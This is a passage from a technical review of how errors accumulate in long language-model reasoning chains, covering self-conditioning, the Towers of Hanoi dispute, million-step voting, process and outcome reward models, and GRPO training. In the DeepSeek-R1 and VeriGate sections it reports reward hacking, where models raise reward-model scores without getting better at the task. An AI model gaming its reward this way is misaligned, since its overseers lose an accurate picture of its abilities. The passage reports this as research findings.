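This is the arithmetic behind Harth's point that mistakes matter little to someone who reliably catches them. It doesn't specify how they are caught. A separate evaluator could find them, the model could find them by rereading its own text, or a later contradiction could force a second look. Some errors also can't be undone, as when an AI agent deletes the only copy of a file.

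### Where real errors break the formulas

All of these models are illustrations. They assume that every step is equally likely to go wrong and that every draw is independent, but neither assumption holds for language models.

Redrawing a rejected step is the weakest point, because the model may repeat its mistake. An average error rate of 1% could mean that the model has a 1% chance of failing at each step, or that it fails every time on one step in a hundred. In the second case, redrawing produces the same mistake until the evaluator accepts it, and the error rate stays at 1%. A perfect evaluator would prevent a false answer by rejecting the step every time, but the chain could then continue only with a different method or outside help.

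Errors also matter more in some places than in others. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply to LeCun that most tokens are nearly forced by grammar and by what the text has already established. They cite a measurement in which only about 9% of tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context. They propose two error rates, a larger one for *k* key tokens and a much smaller one for the rest:

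P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

If the ordinary tokens are almost always right, a 1,000-token text with 90 key tokens succeeds about 40% of the time when the key error rate is 1%. But if key tokens stay at 9% of the text, success still declines exponentially, to about 0.01% at 10,000 tokens. Arbuzov and colleagues get a gentler decline by assuming that *k*, the number of key tokens, grows more slowly than the text or stops growing once the main decisions are made. They acknowledge that nobody has measured *k* and the two error rates together on one benchmark. Their idea still suggests placing checks at the few points where a wrong choice would change everything after it, which could work better than checking at any fixed interval.

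*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) directly tested how accuracy falls as tasks get longer. Three reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, were given about 200,000 prompts across eight repetitive tasks, including reversing lists, adding long numbers and multiplying. The formula for independent errors fit the results poorly.

Their explanation starts from the attention mechanism, which has to pick out the few tokens that matter at each step. It also picks up a little of the irrelevant ones, and these small disturbances add up over a long text. Nothing visible happens until the disturbance is large enough to push the model to a wrong token. The resulting formula has two parameters, a noise rate *r* (unrelated to the recovery rate above) and the number *q* of directions in which errors can go. For q = 2 it simplifies to

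accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

where *c* is the length of the task. To compare the two shapes, one can choose *r* so that both formulas give 37% at length 100:

| Length | Independent errors, e = 1% | Accumulating noise, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | Almost 100% |
| 50 | 61% | 84% |
| 100 | 37% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.5% |

Accuracy stays near 100% for short tasks, drops sharply as tasks get longer, and then declines more slowly than LeCun's formula predicts. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar sharp drop on other repetitive tasks, typically at lengths between 10 and 300, far below the amount of text the models can take in.

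If errors behave like this, cutting a task into short pieces with a fresh start for each could remove most of them before any evaluator is involved. Raju and Netrapalli also point out that choosing a token corrects small errors, because the system rounds a slightly inaccurate internal result to the nearest token. A model that reasoned in internal states without writing text would lose this protection.

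The formula did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all, possibly because the model switches methods as numbers get longer. It did fit once the prompt prescribed one method. All eight tasks repeat a simple operation on a small set of symbols, so the curve may look different for a proof or a legal argument.

### Errors that breed more errors

Sinha and colleagues wanted to know whether models fail at long tasks because they can't work out what to do or because they can't keep doing it. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. Each turn, they supplied a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

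The main test covered seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, answering directly without a chain of thought. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant error rate of 1% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Looking up numbers and adding pairs of numbers each caused almost no errors when tested alone, so the difficulty seems to lie in combining them while keeping track of a total.

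The models' per-turn accuracy also fell as the runs went on. Inheriting a wrong total doesn't explain the decline by itself, because the researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it had reported before. To find the cause, they rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

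Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was fully correct. Their accuracy fell as the share of planted errors rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They think it probably happens because training teaches a model to continue a text plausibly, and a plausible continuation of a text full of mistakes contains more mistakes. Larger models handled long histories better, but they were no more resistant to errors in them.

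Self-conditioning makes early checking more valuable than the formulas suggest, because removing one error also prevents some of the errors it would have caused. Something similar may happen in practical work. The researchers read published records of failed runs by AI agents and judged that the pattern resembled self-conditioning in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (a simulated household). These figures are rough because it is often debatable whether a given step was a mistake.

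The Qwen3 models did not self-condition when they were allowed to think before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce correct results instead of plausible continuations. The system also removed their reasoning from earlier turns, so they may have approached each turn afresh. In the chains that the researchers read, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers. Showing an ordinary model only its most recent turns also helped. None of these remedies adds an evaluator. Telling the models to recheck their totals had mixed results.

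In a final test, the researchers supplied many words at once and looked for the longest list that a model could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, no model managed more than six words. With a chain of thought, GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These were leading models in 2025, and newer ones would probably go further.

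If GPT-5's errors were independent and it never repaired any, its result would imply an error rate of about 0.01% per word. But this test scored only the final sum. A model that made ten times as many mistakes and fixed most of them could have scored the same, so the result can't separate good generation from good self-checking. Addition is also easier because a model can sum a list in any order or in groups. The researchers therefore repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, and models could again handle much longer chains when they used thinking.

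### The Towers of Hanoi dispute

The best-known dispute over long chains concerns the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another. The player moves one disk at a time and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves without making any single move harder.

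Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on this and three other puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. It began to fail at eight disks, which take 255 moves, and its accuracy fell to zero with more disks. Near the point where accuracy collapsed, models also wrote shorter chains of thought, though they had room for longer ones. The researchers concluded that the models' reasoning breaks down beyond a certain complexity.

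Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help, which surprised the researchers because following a method should be easier than finding one. But this is what one would expect if the models already know the method and fail by making a mistake somewhere in hundreds of moves. Raju and Netrapalli's results support that explanation. They gave models a simple rule for each move of a ten-disk puzzle and shuffled the disk labels to rule out memorized solutions. Performance still collapsed, following their curve for accumulating noise.

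*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a preliminary test in which several models wrote a short program to solve 15 disks, with very high accuracy, instead of listing all 32,767 moves. The test shows that the models knew the method, but not whether they could carry it out themselves, because the computer that runs the program makes no slips.

Slips don't explain everything that Shojaee and colleagues found. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through about 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve, so its error rate depended on more than the number of moves made. In a river-crossing puzzle, it went wrong after about four moves, which is too early for accumulated slips to be a good explanation. Poor planning or unfamiliarity with the puzzle seems more likely.

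### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without special training for reasoning, to solve the same puzzle with 20 disks. This version requires 1,048,575 moves, and the solution contained no mistakes.

Each request asked the model for only one move and included no history beyond the previous move. It also contained the rules, a general strategy and the current position of the disks. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position, which the program copied into the next request. With this setup, the error rate per move stayed roughly the same as the number of disks increased. Small models also did about as well as more expensive reasoning models.

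For each move, the system collected several answers and accepted one once it was three votes ahead of every other. Let *p* be the probability that a single answer is right, and suppose that all wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins a race to a lead of *k* votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If the model is wrong once in a thousand moves and k = 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves, and the system solves the whole puzzle 99.9% of the time. To do as well, the evaluator in the earlier calculation would have to catch 99.9999% of bad steps. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need little more computation per step.

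Meyerson and colleagues also calculated what would happen if each vote covered *m* moves at once. Two answers would then agree only if all *m* moves matched, and the computation needed would grow roughly as 1/p^m, the same factor that made checking at the end take so much computation. Each extra vote would mean writing all *m* moves again, so checking every step takes the least computation.

The votes were less independent than the formula assumes. In a trial with 10,000 random positions, two separate runs never went wrong on the same move. But over the full puzzle, when the system accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong far more often than the one or two times expected by chance. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, often because the model had misread something and was contradicting itself. The system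 therefore threw out any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or broke the required format, which removed many of the shared errors.

One move, number 10,241, took 18 rounds of voting. In the published examples of wrong answers, the model mistook the bottom disk of one peg for its top disk and then moved disk 13 onto it. The wrong answers put disk 13 in different places in the list, so the system counted them as two different answers. If the placements had matched, the system would have counted their votes together for the same illegal move.

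### Whether voting counts as evaluation

Voting judges each step by agreement. The model generates several answers, and a small program counts them, accepts one and rejects the rest. Nothing in the procedure checks whether a move is legal, and no second model reads the answers. A thought generator can therefore be made very reliable without the kind of thought assessor Harth has in mind, provided that its mistakes are rarer than its correct answers and don't coincide.

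Discarding bad answers is closer to ordinary evaluation. The program that screens each reply applies a fixed rule that the new position must contain every disk from 1 to 20 exactly once. The check doesn't establish whether the move is right, but it doesn't need to, because failing such a simple test is a sign that the rest of the answer is also unreliable.

Voting fails when voters make the same errors. *SoK* (2026), a paper on systems in which AI agents trade and check each other's work, proves a limit on majority voting. If each voter errs with probability *e* and the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*, some committees will be wrong with probability at least *ρe*, however many voters they have. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a correlation of only 0.01, this floor is one in 100,000, which would mean about ten wrong moves for such a committee in the 20-disk puzzle.

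*LEAD* (2026), a follow-up on long tasks, found the same weakness in practice. It also found that models need a task split into parts to stay reliable over many steps. But if a model is consistently wrong on one step, majority voting can't correct it, and the solution fails even if the model handles every other step well. An evaluator with a different source of information, such as a program that encodes the puzzle's rules, could still catch the error.

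Sinha and colleagues got only small gains from voting on each running total, even with enough samples from Gemma3-12B to match the amount of text in a chain of thought. The model answered without thinking and with all its earlier turns in the prompt, so its samples probably shared many of the same errors. The model was also usually wrong when each turn contained two words, and voting helps only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. Voting helped much more in the puzzle experiment, where each vote came from a model given a short, clean prompt and an easy question.

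The success over a million moves therefore owes much to how the researchers set up the task. They supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step. The only history the model needed was the position of the disks and the last move, and every move had exactly one right answer. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested execution and not insight, meaning the work of finding a plan.

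They took a small step beyond that in a preliminary experiment with multiplication. GPT-4.1-mini itself split each problem into smaller ones, and further copies of the model voted on how to split it, how to solve the parts and how to combine the results. The system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. But multiplication is still easy to split into parts, and any two correct answers are identical. In a search for a proof, two good next steps may have nothing in common, and a vote that counts exact matches would treat them as competing answers.

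## Rewarding each step or only the answer in training

Meyerson and colleagues made a weak model reliable by checking its work as it went. Developers can also use an evaluator in training to make a model produce fewer errors in the first place. The main dispute about such training has been whether the evaluator needs to judge every step or just the final answer.

In an early study, *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (2022), Jonathan Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on each step with feedback on only the final answer, using grade-school problems. Both led to about the same share of right answers. Among solutions with a right answer, 14.0% from the previous best system contained faulty reasoning. The new methods cut this to 3.4%, but doing so required feedback on steps or a reward model that imitated it.

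### Step labels from people

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) built the best-known process reward model, described in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They taught a version of GPT-4 to write solutions one step per line, then had people label each line of its solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition-style questions. The labelers marked a line positive if it was correct and reasonable, and negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable, and could mark it neutral if it was subtly misleading, or valid but a poor idea. They produced 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

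A second copy of GPT-4 then learned to predict the probability that each step was correct, using labels only up to the first mistake. A solution's score was the product of these probabilities. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, and lowering one of them to 0.1 reduces the score to 0.08.

Because human labels are expensive, the researchers mostly collected them for solutions that their current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. Each of these solutions must have contained a mistake that the reward model had missed. In a smaller simulation, labels on solutions chosen this way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on randomly chosen ones.

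The researchers tested the reward model with best-of-N selection, using it to choose the best of many solutions to each problem. The chosen solution was correct for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. The reward model beat both majority voting and a reward model trained on final answers, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. But the two reward models were trained on different solutions, and the one trained on final answers had about ten times as many.

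A smaller experiment removed that difference. The large process reward model replaced the human readers and labeled the same solutions both step by step and as a whole. A third set of labels came from checking only the final answers. The researchers trained a small reward model on each set and used it to pick the best of 500 solutions. The model trained on step labels did best at every amount of training data. The model trained on whole-solution labels came second, ahead of the one trained on answer checks, because the large model could reject solutions that reached the right answer through bad reasoning.

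The advantage also held on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams. When choosing among 100 solutions per question, the process reward model picked a correct one 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting.

All these results concern ranking finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did no reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions, so their experiment doesn't show whether step rewards produce a better reasoner.

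### Step labels from rollouts

In *Math-Shepherd* (2024), Peiyi Wang and colleagues replaced the human readers with automatic scoring. They cut a solution off after each step, had a model finish it several times and checked the final answers. In the simplest version, a step counts as good if at least one continuation reaches the right answer. Using these scores as rewards raised a small Mistral model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 77.9% to 84.1%.

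These labels estimate value, but they are lenient. With eight rollouts, a step from which the model succeeds only 5% of the time gets a good label about a third of the time. A step with a 30% success rate gets one 94% of the time.

Human and rollout labels can therefore disagree. In the quadratic equation from the introduction, a careful reader would reject the line "so x = 3 is the only solution", but rollouts would label it good because nearly all of them would end in the right answer. Conversely, if a model can't finish a difficult proof, rollouts will label a sound first half bad.

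Human labels come much closer to measuring local validity, but OpenAI's readers also considered whether a step was reasonable. They could therefore have marked a valid step, such as multiplying the whole equation by 4, as neutral.

*ProcessBench* (2024), by Chujie Zheng and colleagues, tests how well evaluators judge validity by asking them to find the first step that human experts consider wrong, or report that there is none. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Fan, Cong and colleagues, lists scores for two evaluators built on the same model with 7 billion parameters. The one trained on OpenAI's human labels scored 56.5 out of 100, and the one trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels scored 28.9. The gap was small on grade-school problems, at 68.2 against 62.5, but much larger on the hardest problems, at 44.3 against 7.7.

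The two sets of training solutions also differed in other ways, so the type of label may not explain the whole gap. Still, rollout labels should be least reliable for judging whether a step is valid when the problem is hard, because a model often fails on hard problems even from a correct start.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the answer key

DeepSeek's R1, the model that solved Harth's card puzzle, showed how far training can go without judging steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company first trained a version called R1-Zero from a base model, with no human-written examples of reasoning. A program compared mathematical answers with a key and ran code against tests. The model earned one reward for a right answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer between the required markers, but none for the quality of the reasoning itself.

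For each question, the model wrote 16 solutions. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compared each solution's reward with the rewards of the whole group:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / (standard deviation)

Here *r_i* is the reward of solution *i*. If four of the 16 solutions are right and only the answer reward matters, each right solution gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes every token in a solution more or less likely according to that one number. A false step in a solution with the right answer is therefore reinforced as much as the good steps around it.

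On AIME 2024, a demanding mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its chains of thought grew much longer and began to include checks of its own work.

GRPO also has no learned critic. An older method, PPO, usually trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward from unfinished text (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*). GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. In Byrnes's terms for the brain, R1-Zero had an actor and a source of reward but no critic, even in training. Its success is strong evidence that a model can learn long mathematical reasoning without a separate evaluator of unfinished thoughts.

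DeepSeek's researchers avoided learned reward models for reasoning, both those that score steps and those that score outcomes. They had found that long training with such models leads to reward hacking, in which the model being trained raises its score without getting better at the task. Retraining the reward model to keep up would have required more computation and complicated the process.

In their account of failed attempts, the researchers give further reasons for dropping process reward models. Steps in general reasoning were hard to define, and judging whether a step was right was also hard. Automatic labels weren't good enough, and human labeling couldn't be done on the necessary scale. The researchers thought that process reward models were useful for ranking solutions or guiding a search, but that their benefit in large-scale training was too small to justify the resources they required.

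They also tried tree search, inspired by the Go program AlphaGo. The system divided answers into parts and used a value model to decide which partial answers to extend. Text offers far more possible continuations than a board game, so they limited how far the search could branch, and it got stuck on mediocre solutions. The quality of the search also depended on the value model, which was hard to train. They concluded that search could help at run time, but they couldn't get the model to keep improving by learning from its own searches.

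This is one team's experience, and a better step evaluator might have changed the result. DeepSeek did use learned reward models where no answer key existed, training the final R1 model partly on their scores for helpfulness and safety. It used these preference scores only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use risked reward hacking.

### The cost of seeing only the total

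R1-Zero's success doesn't settle whether feedback on only the answer is inherently much less informative than feedback on each step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that it isn't under certain conditions.

In this setting, a chain has *H* steps and each step earns a reward. The learner receives every reward under process supervision, but only their sum under outcome supervision. It learns from a fixed collection of chains, *D*, that an earlier policy produced. The learner searches a set *𝓡* of candidate reward functions for the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the recorded totals. It can then treat these estimated rewards as step labels.

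The theorem limits how wrong the estimates can be about a new policy π. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≲ H^(3/2) × √(C(π) × log(|𝓡|/δ) / |D|)

J(π) is the policy's true average total reward, and Ĵ(π) is the same average computed from the learned step rewards. |D| is the number of recorded chains, |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions, and ≲ means "at most, ignoring constant factors." C(π) measures coverage.

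Rearranging the bound shows that an error of at most ε requires roughly H³ × C(π) × log(|𝓡|/δ) / ε² chains. If everything else stays the same, doubling the chain length multiplies this number by eight. This growth is steep but polynomial. If the growth were exponential, with the number doubling at every step, ten more steps would multiply it by about a thousand.

Coverage describes how well the old data represents what the new policy does. For each situation and possible next step, it compares the two policies by dividing how often the new one reaches that situation and takes that step by how often the old one did. C(π) is the largest of these ratios. If the new policy relies on a move that hardly appears in the data, C(π) is large and the data contains little information about that move.

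Suppose a task has 20 choices between two options. The old policy chose at random, and the new one always picks the first option. If the situation is the number of choices made so far, the new policy takes each of its steps twice as often as the old one, so C(π) is 2. But the new policy produces its complete chain of 20 choices about a million times as often as the old one. Jia and colleagues showed that coverage of single steps is enough, whereas earlier analyses seemed to need coverage of complete chains.

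The proof depends on chains that pass through the same situation halfway, after different beginnings and before different endings. Comparing two chains with the same ending but different beginnings shows which beginning has the higher reward. A learned reward function could overrate a beginning and underrate an ending by amounts that cancel in one chain, but the errors would show up when the same beginning leads to a different ending.

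Written reasoning fits this picture badly because a language model's state is all the text so far, which means different beginnings never lead to the same state. In the example, the state before the last choice would record the previous 19, and C(π) would also be about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for tokens, step coverage essentially becomes coverage of whole chains. The polynomial guarantee is useful for text only if the learner can recognize when different passages are equivalent, such as two derivations that have reached the same equation.

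The theorem also assumes data collected in advance, whereas R1-Zero kept learning from new solutions it generated. The theorem shows that adding up the rewards doesn't by itself make learning exponentially harder, but it doesn't guarantee that a language model will learn efficiently when only its final answers are rewarded.

### Turning forecasts into step rewards

Jia and colleagues also examined whether rollout scores make good rewards. The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the reward a policy can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then continues as usual. The advantage subtracts what it could expect before taking the action:

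A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

When a language model is rewarded only at the end, the Q of a step is the value of the text including that step. If a step raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.62 to 0.80, its Q is 0.80 and its advantage is the increase, 0.18.

Added up over a chain, the advantages cancel almost completely:

[V(s₂) − V(s₁)] + [V(s₃) − V(s₂)] + … + [R − V(s_H)] = R − V(s₁)

Because V(s₁) depends on the problem and not on anything the model writes, maximizing the sum of advantages is the same as maximizing the final reward, *R*. This holds even if the forecasts are for a poor policy, as long as they are accurate for that policy.

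Q-values don't cancel when added up. Their sum is V(s₂) + V(s₃) + … + R, so a model can get a high total by reaching a promising position early and staying there. Jia and colleagues constructed a two-step example in which this makes training go wrong. One can picture the solver choosing either an ambitious method or a safe one, then carrying it out well or badly. The Q-values come from a policy that carries out both methods badly, so choosing the ambitious method has a Q-value of 0 and choosing the safe one has a Q-value of 1/2.

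| Path | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious method, done well | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ambitious method, done badly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe method, done well | 2/3 | 7/6 | 2/3 |
| Safe method, done badly | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

A learner that maximizes Q-values chooses the safe method and earns 2/3 when it could have earned 1, while one that maximizes advantages chooses the ambitious method. Jia and colleagues cite Math-Shepherd as a method that relies on Q-functions. They object to adding up such scores as training rewards, but the scores may still be useful for ranking finished solutions.

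Advantages still measure value and not validity, so a false but helpful statement earns a positive one.

### When the answer reveals little about early steps

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, reaches a gloomier conclusion about long chains. The paper asks how many final results one needs to tell whether a particular early step was good. Each later step blurs the difference between chains that began well and chains that began badly. If at most a fraction η of the difference survives each step, by a standard statistical measure, then judging step *t* of a chain with *H* steps requires at least

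n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^(H−t) × Δ²)

results. Δ² is the size of the difference right after the step, and ε is the error one is willing to accept. With η = 0.9 and Δ² = 0.1, a million results are enough to judge steps up to about 110 steps before the end. With η = 0.7, the limit is about 32. Collecting twice as many results at η = 0.9 extends the reach by fewer than seven steps.

The recovery model from the previous section shows where the blur can come from. When a chain can recover, an early mistake is less likely to make the answer wrong, but it is also harder to detect from the answer. With the same error rate of 1% and recovery rate of 5%, if one chain has just made a mistake and another hasn't, the gap between their chances of being on course shrinks by 6% per step. It falls to 4.5 percentage points after 50 steps and 0.2 after 100. By the usual standards of statistical testing, detecting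 the first gap takes about a thousand chains of each kind, and detecting the second takes about half a million.

If only the answer matters, though, a mistake in a step that changes the chance of success by 0.2 points usually does little harm. The fading signal is a serious problem when success is rare. A good first step might raise the chance of solving a very hard problem from zero to one in a million, so the step is essential, but its benefit is almost impossible to detect from results. The fading signal also matters when someone needs the step itself to be right.

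This largely explains why Emadi's result is compatible with the theorem of Jia and colleagues. Their theorem limits the error in a policy's total reward, while Emadi's result concerns a single step, whose effect on the total may be negligible. The assumptions about coverage also differ. Jia and colleagues get a polynomial overhead only if coverage stays bounded, and Emadi argues that long reasoning chains don't meet this condition because their coverage worsens exponentially with length.

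Neither result shows how fast the signal fades in a real language model. Emadi's closest matches between theory and measurement come from artificial chains with known parameters. The bound also treats each step in isolation. A language model uses the same weights throughout a chain, so what it learns from late steps can improve its early ones.

Sampling more continuations from the same point has limited benefit. On GSM8K, Emadi found that their results had a correlation of about 0.49, so even a large number of continuations gave only about as much information as two independent ones. Emadi proposes checking some intermediate steps. If every step degrades the signal equally, the checks work best when evenly spaced, and their number must grow almost in proportion to the length of the chain.

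Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), studies a different task, training a verifier to recognize good chains. Guo claims that step labels reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of about n/ln n for chains of *n* steps, or 6.7 for 20 steps. The claim applies when different reasoners can produce the same answers through different steps. Guo considers the reduction compatible with the theorem of Jia and colleagues, because n/ln n is well within a polynomial factor.

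The derivation of the n/ln n ratio is doubtful. The theorem's error bounds for the two kinds of label have almost the same form, and solving them for the number of examples gives a ratio that approaches one for large training sets. Guo's experiment on MATH is better evidence. In it, a verifier trained on answers needed about 4.8 times as many examples as one trained on step labels.

The horizon in Guo's title refers to a separate claim that accuracy collapses after about 19 to 31 steps of reasoning and that no amount of training can prevent it. A related paper, also called *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), reports that further training on reasoning traces recovered less than three percentage points. However, its mathematical bound is on the chance that a chain contains no errors, and the paper doesn't apply it directly to the accuracy of final answers. Guo's measurements come from older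 models such as GPT-4o. GPT-5 handled far longer chains of additions in the test by Sinha and colleagues, so the claimed ceiling can't hold for sequential tasks in general.

### A step evaluator trained on answers

Fan and colleagues trained a good step evaluator from answers alone, using a method called TIPS, so answers must contain a fair amount of usable information about steps. In TIPS, a model reads a finished solution, reasons about it, labels each step right or wrong and then predicts whether the final answer is correct. It earns a reward only if that prediction is right, and its step labels are never checked.

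The method works because finding a mistake in a solution helps the model predict that the answer is wrong. In one example, the problem is to compute 0 raised to a very large positive power, which is 0. The solution wrongly applies the rule that a positive number raised to the power 0 equals 1, and gets 1. A model that finds this mistake will predict that the answer is wrong and earn the reward, which reinforces the way it checked the steps.

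With 3,200 labeled solutions, this training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on ProcessBench from 60.3 to 85.2. An evaluator built on a closely related model of the same size and trained on rollout labels scored 61.7. Earlier methods that learned step scores from answers did much worse, even with 197,000 solutions. OpenAI's o1-mini scored higher, at 87.9, without any special training for the test.

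Fan and colleagues also derived conditions under which the method should fail. If the model can guess the verdict without checking the steps, or if the steps only loosely determine the outcome, training gives it no incentive to learn to check them. The results on tasks for AI agents, where a flawed action often doesn't ruin the outcome, fit this prediction. The same model improved only from 43.7% to 49.1% at finding the first error in those tasks.

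Rewarding only the answer can therefore teach a model a great deal about steps when the answer depends on them. In TIPS, looking for mistakes helps the model earn its reward, which depends on judging the solution. But a model trained to solve problems earns the same reward for a right answer whether or not its reasoning was sound.

### Right answers through wrong steps

ProcessBench also shows how often models reach the right answer despite faulty reasoning. Zheng and colleagues had experts examine solutions with correct final answers from several open models. The experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of these solutions to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to the hardest problems, which came from mathematics olympiads and similar competitions. For these models, a correct answer to a hard problem was weak evidence that every step was valid. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer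 ones may do better.

Answer rewards can still favor sound reasoning on average. Suppose half of a model's chains are sound and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the unsound half reach it 30% of the time. Under GRPO's formula, with a large group, sound chains get an average advantage of about +0.6 and unsound ones about −0.6. Training therefore makes sound reasoning more common, although an unsound chain that happens to reach the right answer still gets about +0.8.

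Xumeng Wen and colleagues made this argument formally in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025). They also tested it on competition mathematics, counting a problem as solved only if the answer was correct and another language model judged the reasoning correct. By that standard, models trained with answer rewards did better than their base models, even when both could make many attempts. The result depends on the judging model, which can miss errors, and on sound reasoning being more likely than unsound reasoning to reach the correct answer.

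In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Kaya Stechly and colleagues found a case where the content of the steps hardly mattered. They trained small transformers to find paths through mazes, using examples that contained a search algorithm's record followed by the solution. For some models, they replaced each record with one from an unrelated maze. These models did about as well as those trained on correct records, and sometimes better on unfamiliar kinds of maze, so the intermediate text helped for some reason other than its meaning. The result shows that good answers after a plausible chain don't prove that the chain was valid or that the model relied on it. It doesn't show that large reasoning models ignore what they write, because the models tested were small and learned by imitation.

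Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, tested answer rewards in chess, where a program could check the reasoning. They first taught models to analyze a position in a fixed format, listing candidate moves, likely continuations and each side's chance of winning, and then trained them on chess puzzles. One version earned rewards only for the right move and for following the format, while the other also earned them for claims that agreed with the rules and with Stockfish, a strong chess program. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model.

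| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Answer rewards only | Answer and step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best move found | 21.2% | 53.4% | 53.6% |
| Average error in stated chance of winning | 31 points | 45 points | 22 points |
| Chosen move is the one rated highest | 96% | 72% | 98% |

With answer rewards alone, the model became much better at finding the right move but worse at explaining why it was good. In more than a quarter of positions, it chose a move other than the one it had just rated highest. Step rewards repaired the analysis but barely changed how often the model found the right move. Kim and colleagues saw the same decline on GSM8K, where answer-only training improved accuracy while the arithmetic in the steps got worse.

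The chess format may exaggerate the problem, because the researchers required the model to make claims it didn't need for choosing a move. That also helps reconcile the experiment with Wen's, since rewarding the answer improves the steps that the answer depends on and does little to improve the rest. In both Kim's and Uesato's experiments, step feedback mainly improved the reasoning and did little for final accuracy.

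### Step scores as a fallback

Answer rewards can fail to guide training on hard problems. If all 16 solutions to a question are wrong, they receive the same reward, so GRPO has no basis for reinforcing one over another. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will fail on all 16 attempts 85% of the time. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) found that a model with 1.5 billion parameters failed on every attempt for 45.6% of MATH problems and 82.9% of problems in a harder set, DAPO-MATH. One full round of training reduced the DAPO-MATH figure only to 78.2%.

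VeriGate uses a process reward model only when every solution to a question is wrong. Each step then gets the sum of the process reward model's scores from that step to the end of the solution, and this sum is compared with the average over the whole group of solutions. The model being trained can learn this way from the better parts of failed attempts. If some solutions are right and others wrong, training uses only the answer key, as usual.

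Agrawal and colleagues report that accuracy on six mathematics tests rose by an average of about 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Step scores can therefore improve accuracy as well as validity, at least for small models on problems they rarely solve, where the fading signal from answers should hinder training most.

When step scores replaced the answer key throughout training, the model learned to get higher scores, but its share of correct answers stayed flat. Process reward models are also less reliable on hard problems. On DAPO-MATH, many correct solutions got low scores, so VeriGate has to rely on its scorer on the problems where it is least reliable.

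Comparing solutions within a group removes one way to cheat. If a stylistic habit raises every summed score by the same amount, the differences between scores don't change, so training doesn't reward the habit. But a phrase that adds a small bonus to each step would still be rewarded, because a solution with more steps would get the bonus more often. Summed Q-values have a similar flaw, since they reward a model for staying in promising positions.

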